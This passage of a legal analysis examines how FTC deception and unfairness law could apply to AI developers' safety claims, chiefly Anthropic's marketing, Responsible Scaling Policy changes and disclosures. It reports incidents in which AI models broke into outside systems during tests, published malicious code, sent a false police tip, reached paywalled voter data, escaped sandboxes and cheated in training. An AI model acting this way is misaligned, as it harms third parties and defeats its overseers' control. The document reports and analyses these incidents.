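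Accounts differ on whether there was a paywall. Curi and Isenstadt reported that Claude bypassed one, citing both Anthropic and Georgia officials. But the secretary of state's office said the data was available on its free public Data Hub, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data* (2026). Part of the disagreement may be about which data required a fee. Anthropic told Wickert and Groves that anyone could derive the counts from voter data that the state sells, and a state may charge for detailed files while publishing totals for free. This distinction does not fully explain the disagreement, because Anthropic had also said that the information on the dashboard itself normally required a fee.

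The case was probably among those Anthropic described on 9 October without naming the state. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Claude accessed Georgia state vote count data behind paywall* (2026) pointed to the category of data behind a token or a fee. Anthropic had told the secretary of state's office and the White House about the incident weeks before the news broke. An unnamed source told Curi and Isenstadt that federal officials had urged Georgia to disclose it sooner.

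### The cases in the S-1

Anthropic's S-1 describes test sessions that lasted 10 to 34 hours. It reports that a model took administrator control of a third party's system, that one person's data was viewed and that Anthropic suspended evaluations. These incidents are almost certainly the four intrusions that Anthropic had disclosed by 9 September, although some press accounts presented them as new.

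The length of the sessions is the best evidence that these incidents are the four intrusions in Anthropic's September assessment, which gives the same range for their runs, roughly 10 to 34 hours. A second set of incidents would be unlikely to match that range at both ends. The administrator control and the personal data match the January case involving Opus 4.6, and the suspension matches the halt in cybersecurity tests that began on 23 July. All of these details can be explained without a fifth intrusion.

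The table lists the incidents involving Claude that were public by 26 October.

| Date | Model | Event | People affected | Source of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took administrator control of an outside system during a test | A third party and at least one individual whose information the model read | Anthropic, 9 September |
| Between April and July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as a fictional target | The company and people in its user data | Anthropic, 30 July |
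| Between April and July 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious code during a test | Operators of 15 systems, including a security company whose database the model entered | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Between April and July 2026 | Internal research model | Broke into a company's systems after losing its test target | The company | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Reported 4 August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Exceeded the scope of a UK government test in nine of 43 runs | Real people and organizations, unnamed | AISI, 4 August |
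| 18 July 2026 | Not named in early reports | Sent a false homicide tip | Philadelphia police | Philadelphia police, 9 October |
| Not given | Claude, version not given | Collected aggregate voter counts | Georgia's secretary of state's office; no individual voter records | Axios, 25 October, confirmed by Anthropic |
| Reported 9 October 2026 | Claude | Other unintended actions, some on government websites | Unnamed organizations, including government agencies | Anthropic, 9 October |

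### Incidents at OpenAI, Google and Meta

Other developers have had comparable incidents. In the Hugging Face breach, unlike in Anthropic's four cases, the models had to exploit a previously unknown software flaw to get out. The Next Web reported that OpenAI later disclosed that two more models had escaped their tests. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog, lists a September report that OpenAI agents had posted ChatGPT users' images to outside websites in 53 instances. That comes closer to directly affecting consumers than most of the Claude incidents do. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed that one of its models entered another company's systems during a test. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies.

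## When a safety claim counts as deceptive

A company breaks Section 5 if it misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, even if it believed what it said. The FTC (1983) set out this test in its *Policy Statement on Deception*, a letter to a congressional committee. Two commissioners dissented, but the agency adopted the test in a decision the following year, and federal courts have used it since. The FTC has not accused Anthropic of deception, but its past cases suggest how it would judge an AI developer's safety claims.

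### What the FTC has to show

The FTC must first show a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. A representation can be express or implied. Because a claim only has to be likely to mislead, the FTC doesn't have to find a customer who believed it. It also doesn't have to prove intent, although evidence of what the seller knew can help it show that the claim was material.

The FTC judges the overall impression that an advertisement or sale creates. Accurate body text or fine print may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. AI developers often publish short marketing pages alongside long technical reports on their models' risks, and a warning deep in a report might not correct a misleading marketing page. But the FTC also considers whether consumers could find the missing information elsewhere, so a developer that had publicized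 its incidents would have a better defense than one that had hidden them.

Silence alone is harder for the FTC to challenge. An omission is deceptive when the company's other statements, or the sale itself, would leave buyers with a false belief, not merely when the missing information would have helped them. In 1980, for example, the FTC charged Ford with failing to tell buyers about an engine defect that was allegedly widespread and costly to repair. On this reasoning, a developer that did not disclose a test failure would face greater legal risk if it had advertised its careful testing than if it had never mentioned testing.

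The FTC also considers how consumers acting reasonably would understand the claim. A company isn't liable for every odd interpretation, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But a claim is deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, even if most people read it differently. If the seller aims a claim at a particular group, such as children or doctors, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

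This rule matters for a word like "safe," which people understand in different ways. In a 1972 case, the FTC challenged advertisements in which Firestone called its product "the safe tire" and described its inspections. In a survey, about 15% of people took the advertisement to mean that every tire was free of defects. An appeals court upheld the FTC's decision, treating that share as large enough to make the advertisement deceptive. An AI company that called its model safe could face a similar argument about the rare cases in which the model does something dangerous.

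The last element is materiality, which means that the claim is likely to affect what consumers buy or how they use it. The FTC presumes that a claim is material if it is express, if it significantly involves health or safety, or if the seller knew, or should have known, that it was false. The company can offer evidence against any of these presumptions. If none applies, the FTC may need evidence of materiality, such as a reliable survey or proof that people pay more for a product with the advertised feature. It does not have to prove a separate injury, because it assumes that consumers who would have chosen differently have been harmed.

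### The evidence behind a claim

A claim can be deceptive even if nobody proves it false. A company that makes an objective claim in an advertisement usually implies that it has grounds for the claim, so it misleads customers about the evidence if it lacks those grounds. Lawyers call the required evidence substantiation.

In a separate policy statement on substantiation, the FTC wrote that advertisers must have a reasonable basis for a claim before they publish it. A developer therefore could not defend a claim about its model's safety by running the first proper test after the FTC asked for the results.

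How much evidence a company needs depends partly on what it said. If it says "tests prove" something, the FTC expects it to have at least the level of proof it advertised. If the advertisement mentions no particular kind of support, the agency assumes consumers expect the company to have a reasonable basis for the claim. What counts as reasonable depends on the product, the consequences of a false claim, the cost of getting evidence and what experts in the field would consider adequate.

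That last factor is hard to apply to AI because experts do not agree on which tests would show that an advanced model is safe. A model may also behave differently in a test than in use. A developer could say that it followed the best methods available, which would support a claim that it had run certain tests but might not support a claim that the model was safe.

### Objective claims, puffery, opinions and promises

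The table gives an invented example of each kind of statement an AI company might make.

| Kind of statement | Invented example | When it could be deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Objective claim | "Our model refuses 99% of requests to write malware" | It is false, or the company lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim |
| Puffery | "The AI you'll wish you'd met sooner" | Rarely, unless the context leads consumers to take it seriously |
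| Opinion | "We think our model has good judgment" | The company doesn't believe it, or consumers reasonably take it as a statement of fact |
| Forecast | "Our next model will be safer" | The company doesn't believe it, or lacks the grounds it implies |
| Promise | "We will test every model before release" | The company never meant to keep it, or keeps advertising it after breaking it |

Puffery is obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. According to a legal outline from the ANA (2024), an advertisers' trade association, companies need no evidence for puffery, but the same words can be an objective claim in another context. The FTC once rejected a puffery defense from a company that had called a television antenna an "electronic miracle," because the company's other exaggerated claims made the phrase more believable. The word "responsible" might be puffery on its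 own, but it could suggest that a company had controlled the risk if it appeared next to a description of specific tests and safeguards.

An honest opinion generally doesn't count as deceptive if consumers understand its source and limits. But the FTC generally treats an expert's opinion as a representation of fact, since consumers tend to rely on experts. A developer knows far more about its models than its customers do, so adding "we believe" to a safety claim might not protect the developer much.

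The 1983 statement has no separate rule for forecasts. The natural reading is that they are opinions about the future, in which case developers could often be wrong about what AI will do without their claims counting as deceptive.

Promises are riskier because customers may choose a company based on them. The online toy seller Toysmart promised customers that it would never share their personal information with third parties, then tried to sell its customer list when it went out of business. The FTC sued it for deception in 2000. A company can change a policy, but it risks a deception claim if people bought the product because of the old one, or if the old promise stays on its website.

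### The FTC's cases about AI products

The FTC has applied these rules to several AI companies, usually over a specific claim about what a product could do. The companies in the first three cases below settled, so no court decided whether the FTC was right.

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. In 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found the tool only 53% accurate on general-purpose content, barely better than guessing. According to the agency, Workado had said that the tool was developed using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, when the model had been trained or fine-tuned only on academic writing. The case was simple because the claim and the test result were both numbers. In AI safety testing, too, good results on one kind of task are not evidence for a claim about other kinds.

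DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer." The FTC alleged in 2024 that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed at the level of a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to check its legal features. The agency did not need to show how often the chatbot gave bad advice, because the company lacked adequate evidence that the advice was good. All five commissioners, including Ferguson, voted for the case.

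Evolv sold security scanners to schools, hospitals and stadiums. In a November 2024 complaint, the FTC said Evolv had falsely claimed that its AI scanners could detect all weapons while ignoring harmless items. The evidence included a 2022 case in which a student carried a seven-inch knife past a scanner and stabbed another student at school. Evolv's case is the closest of these to a dispute over AI safety, since people relied on the product to prevent physical harm and could not easily check how well it worked.

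In Rytr's case, by contrast, the FTC objected mainly to what customers could do with the product, an AI writing assistant that could produce detailed customer reviews from very little information. In 2024 the agency alleged that Rytr had given its users the means to deceive people and had also acted unfairly. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. In December 2025 the FTC, under his leadership, set aside its order against Rytr in response to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. It concluded that the complaint had not met the requirements of the FTC Act and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

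The Rytr decision offers some reassurance to developers whose customers misuse their models, but little to a company that makes false claims about its own product. The FTC finalized its order against Workado in August 2025, also under Ferguson, so it was still pursuing ordinary deception cases about AI.

### Business customers

Evolv sold to organizations, and much of Anthropic's business also comes from companies. The FTC has long treated businesses as consumers when they buy something. In *FTC v. IFC Credit Corp.* (2008), a federal court in Illinois accepted that view in a case about equipment leases that small businesses and nonprofits had signed. In August 2025, the agency sued Air AI, alleging that it had misled entrepreneurs and small businesses about how much they could earn with its sales software.

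It is harder to determine what a business customer would reasonably believe. The FTC judges an advertisement aimed at doctors in light of what doctors know. A large bank that buys access to an AI model may have security experts who read technical reports and negotiate the contract, so it would be less likely than a household subscriber to take "safe" to mean free of risk. But it usually can't inspect the developer's internal tests, so it may have to rely on what the developer says about them.

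### The state suits against OpenAI

The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI on 14 October made a much broader claim than the FTC did in its cases about AI products. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separately in state courts, but the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that OpenAI claimed without basis that its products were safe when they were harmful. The states also dispute a more general claim that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable."

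State consumer protection laws resemble Section 5 but differ in detail. Nebraska, for example, is suing under its Consumer Protection Act, its Uniform Deceptive Trade Practices Act and a law on the design of online services for children, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026).

A general claim of safety is harder to test than Workado's 98% claim, so the states try to show what impression OpenAI created and compare it with what happened. Bernard and Hendrix report that the alleged façade of safety includes the company's largely abandoned nonprofit status, an unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. Few of these facts would make much of a case alone. The states' argument depends on the overall impression they left with parents and other users.

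The states contrast that impression with cases in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, or assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also argue that OpenAI should have known about the dangers from whistleblowers and others inside the company, which would help show materiality under the FTC's test. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. Some of the suits also cover the Hugging Face breach, and Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

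Some of the states' material fits a deception case less well. Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, reports that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. The remark may make OpenAI look callous, but Altman acknowledges a risk in it, so it would help the states mainly as a contrast with more reassuring statements that the company made to its users.

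In a statement reported in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into its product that many other AI products lack. It said that no system can be perfect and that it would keep building safeguards with experts' help. It mentioned parental controls, break reminders and protections suited to a user's age, and said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies.

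This reply addresses whether ChatGPT is reasonably safe for young people, but not whether OpenAI had enough evidence for its earlier claims. The date of each claim could matter because OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. Fortune noted that all the alleged incidents may have happened before then. Better protections would make later safety claims more accurate, but wouldn't correct an earlier claim that misled people when OpenAI made it.

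Florida had made similar allegations on 1 June in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which also names Altman as a defendant. In a summary of the suit, the Attorney General accused OpenAI of "falsely assuring users it was safe." The privacy group EPIC reported that Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe. None of these states has yet proved its case, and a state court's decision would not bind the FTC.

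### Claims about how a company tests its models

California sued OpenAI on 16 November (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). Its case is closer to the questions raised by Anthropic's incidents because it concerns what a developer said about testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misleadingly assured customers and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to contain them.

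As evidence, the state alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The California Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In October, OpenAI had said its review of "misaligned models" had found nothing close to the July incident. Both statements could be accurate if most of the 80 cases were minor.

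Materiality may be the hardest part of a Section 5 case like this. The FTC presumes that safety claims are material, but that presumption is easiest to apply when the product could hurt its buyer, as a bad tire could. An experimental model's attack on another company did not put ChatGPT subscribers in obvious danger. OpenAI could argue that people choose a chatbot for its answers and price, and pay little attention to the developer's test environment.

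The FTC could reply that it presumes express claims are material whatever their subject, and that a business that gives an AI agent access to its computers has good reason to care whether the developer can control its models. The agency also doesn't question consumers' preferences, so if people chose one company because they considered it more responsible, the FTC would not have to show that the product was any better for them as a result. But it might need a survey or customers' testimony to show that they chose the company for that reason.

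### Research papers and executives' essays

AI companies often discuss safety in research papers, blog posts and essays by their leaders rather than in conventional advertisements. The First Amendment strongly protects most speech, but it does not protect misleading commercial speech. The FTC's (2016) policy statement on advertisements that look like news or other articles covers only commercial speech, and it cites the factors the agency used to identify such speech in a 1988 decision about the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds.

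Reynolds had paid newspapers to print what looked like an opinion piece about a study of smoking and heart disease. The FTC refused to treat the format as decisive. The relevant factors include whether the speech refers to a specific product and its attributes, whether it promotes demand for that product, whether the speaker paid to publish it, and whether the speaker had a commercial motive.

A research paper that reports a model's failures would normally be hard to treat as advertising. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), a case between two drug companies, a federal appeals court held that scientific conclusions on a genuinely disputed question were not grounds for a false advertising claim. The result might have been different if the researchers had invented their data.

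But a company can turn research into a commercial claim by using it to sell something. POM Wonderful promoted its pomegranate juice with studies that seemed to show medical benefits, and left out less favorable results. In 2015 another appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that many of the advertisements were deceptive. An AI developer that quoted only its best safety results on a product page would risk a similar finding, even if the paper behind them was careful and complete.

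A chief executive's essay about the future of AI is probably not commercial speech if it argues about policy or risks to society. It would be more likely to count as commercial speech if it described the company's own safeguards to reassure customers. The closest precedent is *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), about press releases and letters in which Nike defended conditions in its suppliers' factories. California's highest court ruled 4–3 that these could be commercial speech because a company was making factual statements about its own operations to an audience that included its customers. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it without deciding that question.

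The Nike ruling is relevant to California's suit against OpenAI, which relies on the same state unfair competition law, but it does not bind the FTC or federal courts applying Section 5. If a judge in the California suit decides whether OpenAI's public statements about testing were commercial speech, other developers will better understand the legal risk of their own blog posts.

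## Anthropic's safety and promotional claims

The FTC has not publicly identified any statement by Anthropic that it believes is false. The person who described the document demands to Curi listed marketing materials and privacy policies only as categories. Readers can still compare Anthropic's public statements with the legal test for deception, but a weakness in one of them does not mean the FTC has charged the company.

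### Product marketing

Some of Anthropic's marketing is too vague to test. *Intro to Claude*, a guide for developers, describes Claude as "trustworthy," which is probably puffery. *Claude enterprise solutions* uses the slogan "Made to pass security review," but follows it with a list of features, such as audit logs and single sign-on, and the security and privacy standards the product meets. A customer would reasonably take the slogan to mean that Claude has those features, and could check whether it does. The slogan has little to do with whether the model behaves safely.

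Anthropic made bolder claims in *Your partner in safer, more responsible AI*, an undated brochure for businesses. The brochure probably dates from late 2024 or early 2025, since it treats Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the latest model. In it, Anthropic says its safety measures significantly reduce the risk of AI behaving in unintended ways, and that this means "fewer PR crises, less downtime, and lower chances of regulatory fines."

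That is a factual claim about results, so Anthropic needed evidence for it. The brochure quotes a product manager at the software company GitLab, who said Claude stood out in an evaluation for avoiding unsafe or deceptive behavior. The quote supports the claim about the model's behavior, but nothing in the brochure measures crises, downtime or fines. If Anthropic had no other data, the FTC could argue that it lacked a reasonable basis for the claim, even if no customer had a crisis.

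Anthropic could answer that business buyers recognize this as a sales pitch about why safety is useful, not as a measured result. That is plausible for large buyers, but less so for small ones that have no way to compare models. Materiality would be easier to show, because the claim is express, concerns safety and appears under a heading about what Anthropic's work means for the customer's business. Of the marketing statements discussed here, this one looks the most open to challenge. But it is old, and the 2026 intrusions are weak evidence against it because they involved later models running without their usual safeguards.

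The brochure also cites independent research suggesting that Claude resists jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety rules) better than other leading models. Anthropic named its source for this claim, a public leaderboard, so the FTC could check whether the ranking supported it at the time of publication. Rankings change as companies release new models, so a comparison that was accurate in 2024 could mislead a reader in 2026.

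Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise* makes a newer, broader claim that the practices and deployments protecting the company's most sensitive research "are the same ones we offer customers." In context, this seems to mean that Anthropic's employees use the same product as its customers. Read literally, it would cover much more, including the measures Anthropic described in August for protecting its models, such as blocking outbound traffic from its computing clusters and monitoring its own AI agents. If customers can't get equivalent protection, the literal claim is too broad, and the FTC would have to decide how many reasonable buyers read it that way.

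### The Responsible Scaling Policy and the promise to pause

Anthropic's best-known commitment is the Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks from AI. The first version, from September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, which required stricter protections for more capable models. PC Gamer quotes the company's original statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if progress outpaced the company's ability to follow the safety procedures. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, also describes a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

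Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. It said the overall risk depends on every developer, so if one paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had previously committed to reducing its models' risks "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same." It now says it cannot commit by itself to following the recommendations it makes for the whole industry.

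| Date | Version | Change relevant to pausing or safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | Anthropic promises to pause if it cannot put the required protections in place |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | It keeps its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but makes the required tests and safeguards less specific |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | It no longer requires its current security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders |
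| February 2026 | 3.0 | It replaces the unconditional commitment with company plans, industry recommendations and promises that depend on competitors |
| April 2026 | 3.1 | It clarifies that it remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | It keeps the conditional promises and lets fewer employees see its unredacted risk reports |

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. In other cases, it says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. It also publishes a roadmap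 of safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments.

Anthropic slowed some of its work in 2026. In February it discarded three days of training on one model because the model was learning to cheat. It froze changes to its training tasks in April and paused some training and tests in the summer. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) noted that the company had earlier argued there was no immediate need to pause as long as its safety guardrails were followed.

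These steps were narrower than the pause Anthropic had promised in 2023, which would have stopped the training of more powerful models. But they seem to have gone further than the 2026 policy required. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that either condition for a mandatory delay had been met, and the company presented the measures as its own decisions to put safety ahead of speed. Its conduct gave customers no assurance, however, that it would act the same way next time.

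The difference between the old and new policies could become important because Anthropic may face the situation in which it once promised to pause. It told investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to the Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026).

Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Breaking the promise would not by itself make it deceptive, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic never intended to keep it. The company announced the change, records each revision in a public log, and says it always meant the policy to be a "living document."

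The old brochure could be more of a problem. Anthropic used it to promote the Responsible Scaling Policy to businesses, describing "clear, actionable criteria" that linked a model's abilities to specific safety mechanisms. Anthropic later decided that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid. If its sales staff kept using the brochure after February 2026, some customers may have relied on a policy that no longer existed. Reasonable customers would know that a company can revise a voluntary policy, but they would expect its sales material to describe the current one.

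It is uncertain whether Anthropic's promise to pause was material. The FTC would normally presume that an express promise matters to customers, but Anthropic could argue that few customers had read a long policy about catastrophic risks. The FTC's best witness would be a customer who signed a long-term contract before February 2026 because of that promise.

### Test results

Anthropic reports tests of its models in system cards, technical documents published alongside the models. In its policy log on 10 February 2026, Anthropic said Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the company's thresholds for AI research ability. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder, as it had noted in the system card, and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like."

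This statement would be a weak basis for a deception case. Anthropic put the qualification next to the conclusion, and the likely readers are specialists who would understand it. Few customers choose a model because it can't yet automate AI research. An early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside system the month before, but Anthropic did not find that intrusion until August. The threshold also measures how capable a model is at research, not whether it stays within its instructions.

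An implied claim could be harder to defend. Customers who see a long list of safety tests may assume that the tests would catch any serious problem. In its September assessment of the intrusions, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests had not caught the problem beforehand. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs of both simulation and reality. It also said that researchers still don't know how to build tests that reliably reflect how a model behaves in use.

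A system card could report accurate results and still leave a wrong impression, depending on its wording and who read it. A security team might know how little a clean result proves, but a customer who saw only a favorable summary on a sales page might not. If Anthropic has made a broad claim based on such tests since September, it would also have difficulty saying it was unaware of the gap.

### Privacy and data retention

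On its enterprise pages, Anthropic says that by default it does not train its models on customers' prompts, data or results. The claim is express and specific, and it matters to businesses with confidential information. To show that it was deceptive, the FTC would need evidence that Anthropic had used data for training without permission, or that "by default" hid exceptions customers would not expect. No such evidence is public, so the claim holds up well on present information.

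In *Claude enterprise solutions*, Anthropic lists data retention controls among its security features, with an asterisked note that only the Claude Enterprise plan includes them. The note appears beside the list, so most business buyers would probably see it. Elsewhere, Anthropic says plainly that individual and team plans lack the enterprise version's data controls.

Anthropic also says that Claude connects to an organization's internal systems "without that data leaving the organization's control." A technical buyer would know that Claude normally processes data on computers run by Anthropic or a cloud provider, and would take "control" to mean permissions and contract terms. A less technical buyer might think the data never leaves the organization's own computers. If a significant minority of the intended customers understood the claim that way, it could be deceptive even if specialists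 were not misled.

Data retention terms affect what customers buy. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists data retention issues with the model Claude Fable among the reasons for the company's slower growth in the third quarter. That is Mowshowitz's interpretation, but Anthropic would struggle to argue that customers do not care how long it keeps their data.

### The July claim about safeguards

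In its first public account of the intrusions, on 30 July 2026, Anthropic said that the safeguards on its generally available models "would have blocked the behaviors identified." This claim is more directly about Anthropic's products than most of its safety research is.

The incidents were the three intrusions that Anthropic disclosed that day. The models had received their usual safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds to released products. A classifier is a separate program that checks a model's inputs and outputs and blocks prohibited activity. Anthropic's point was that the products its customers used had protections that the tested models lacked.

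A reasonable customer would probably conclude that the version of Claude Anthropic sells could not carry out these attacks. The statement covers only generally available models and the behavior in those three cases. It would not reassure the partners who, as Anthropic explained in August, had access to Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards. Anthropic also did not promise that its safeguards would stop every unauthorized action, though a customer who read only a headline or short summary might have thought it did.

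The weak point is the evidence Anthropic had on 30 July, only a week after it started its review. Its July post described what it had found in the transcripts but did not report testing its safeguards against them. Anthropic published results from such tests on 9 September. Those tests found that the cyber classifiers for one model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three attacks. Another set of classifiers, which blocks dangerous actions when Anthropic's coding tool works autonomously, would have blocked two.

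These results support the July claim, but they don't show whether Anthropic had enough evidence when it made the claim. If staff had already run the classifiers on the transcripts, the claim was well supported. Otherwise, Anthropic could still point to earlier tests of the classifiers and to their purpose, which was to stop activities such as writing malware. The FTC might accept that as a reasonable basis. It might also ask why Anthropic referred to its generally available models as a group when it later published results for only one model's classifiers.

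The claim was express and concerned safety, so the FTC would presume it was material. It was also directly relevant to any business that lets Claude work on its computers. The case would therefore depend mainly on Anthropic's internal records from the last week of July, which its answer to the FTC's document demand may include. On the public evidence, the claim looks roughly accurate but perhaps premature, and the FTC would have little reason to bring a case over it alone.

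Anthropic also said in the July post that the intrusions were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It gave this explanation as an opinion, writing "we believe" and saying the distinction was not sharp. It also disclosed evidence against it, including that Mythos 5 had written early in its run that publishing the code on the real internet would be "NOT okay." In September, Anthropic largely withdrew the explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. The correction shows that the July explanation was poorly supported, but not that Anthropic misrepresented its own opinion.

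### Whether safety claims influence customers

In its S-1, Anthropic told investors that its focus on safety attracts enterprise customers. This statement would help the FTC show that the company's safety claims are material, because Anthropic would have difficulty arguing that they don't affect customers' decisions.

Customers quoted in Anthropic's marketing provide more direct evidence that safety can influence a large purchase. In the brochure, an executive at nCino, a banking software company, said one of the first things his team asked about each AI provider was its policy on trust and security. He said Anthropic seemed to be "ahead of the competition," although he also praised the model's performance.

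But not every customer has the same priorities. According to *Claude Enterprise*, the ride-hailing company Lyft tested several models for accuracy and tone, and chose Claude because it sounded like Lyft. The S-1 statement also concerns Anthropic's general reputation, and does not show that anyone bought Claude because of the promise to pause, the July claim about safeguards or any other particular statement.

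The FTC presumes that express safety claims are material, so the S-1 would be more useful if the claim were implied, or if Anthropic argued that its statements about testing were too remote from its products to affect a purchase. The FTC would still want evidence about the claim it was challenging, such as a customer's testimony or internal sales records.

### Whether disclosure is a defense

Anthropic's best reply to a charge of deception is that it has published its models' failures in unusual detail. It disclosed break-ins that the victims it reached had not noticed, and later released the transcript of what it considered the worst case. In its system cards, it reported that one model had recklessly searched for user credentials and that another had rationalized fixing prices in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical. When it revised the Responsible Scaling Policy in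 2024, it listed its lapses in following the first version, including a round of tests finished three days late.

This record would be a strong defense against a claim that Anthropic hid the dangers of its models. It would also help against claims involving large customers, whose security teams can read the reports and ask questions. No one who read Anthropic's full account of the intrusions would conclude that Claude always behaves safely.

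The defense is weaker for a specific claim on a sales page. A small business that reads a claim about fewer crises, or about getting the same protections as Anthropic's own research, may never open a system card, and the FTC does not expect it to search technical reports for corrections. The brochure discusses deceptive AI and other risks, but mostly as general problems that Anthropic's research has uncovered. A reader could easily take them as reasons to buy Claude rather than as limits on what Anthropic was promising. Anthropic's September disclosure of a failure also could not have corrected the impression of someone who signed a contract in May.

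The disclosures could even help the FTC prove what Anthropic knew. If the company promised reliable behavior without qualification after acknowledging that its tests had missed serious problems, FTC staff could use the acknowledgment to argue that it should have known the promise was false. A developer that never looked for failures would have fewer damaging documents, but it would also have less evidence to support its safety claims.

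On balance, Anthropic's disclosures are a good answer to the charge that it misled the public about its general approach to safety. They would be a much weaker defense of a product claim that lacked evidence, unless a disclosure qualifying the claim appeared near it and was clear enough for ordinary customers to notice.

### Warnings about AI as promotion

Anthropic also makes public statements that seem likely to put customers off. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors of possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," and that Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

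Amodei's estimate would be a poor basis for a deception case because it is a forecast about AI in general, and reasonable people know that nobody can measure such a probability. The FTC would also have to show that the estimate affected what people bought, and a high risk of extinction is not an obvious reason to subscribe to Claude.

Critics argue that warnings of catastrophe are themselves advertising, because they make AI sound extraordinarily powerful and the company that gives the warning sound responsible. Ferguson has accused AI firms of frightening the public to win regulations that would hold back smaller competitors. The brochure gives the critics some support, because Anthropic describes in it how AI systems may hide their intentions, sabotage work or manipulate their performance measures, and then offers its own safety research as a reason to choose Claude. According to the Associated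 Press, Anthropic also presents its share sale as a step toward reducing the risks of AI.

A warning that helps a company's sales can still be sincere and accurate. Several of the dangers that Anthropic described have since appeared in its own models, including cheating in training and harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It has also disclosed details that are hard to explain as advertising, such as the 15 outside systems that installed its model's malicious code. Anthropic also does not always emphasize the danger when it has something to sell. Mowshowitz criticizes the S-1, arguing that Anthropic played down both the risks and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety so that it would look like a normal company.

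The FTC would not have to settle this argument about motives. Whatever the company's motives, a warning is lawful if it does not mislead consumers, and it can be deceptive if it contains a false factual claim that affects what they buy. FTC staff would therefore learn more from specific statements in the warnings, such as what Claude did in a test or how it compares with a rival's model, than from Amodei's views on the future of humanity.

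## When harm without a false claim counts as unfair

A company can break Section 5 without misleading anyone. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. This standard doesn't depend on what the company said, so the FTC can apply it to conduct that no advertisement mentions, such as how a developer sets up its safety tests.

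### The three-part test

Congress added the test to Title 15 of the U.S. Code as section 45(n) in 1994. It took the wording from a 1980 policy statement in which the FTC explained what each part means.

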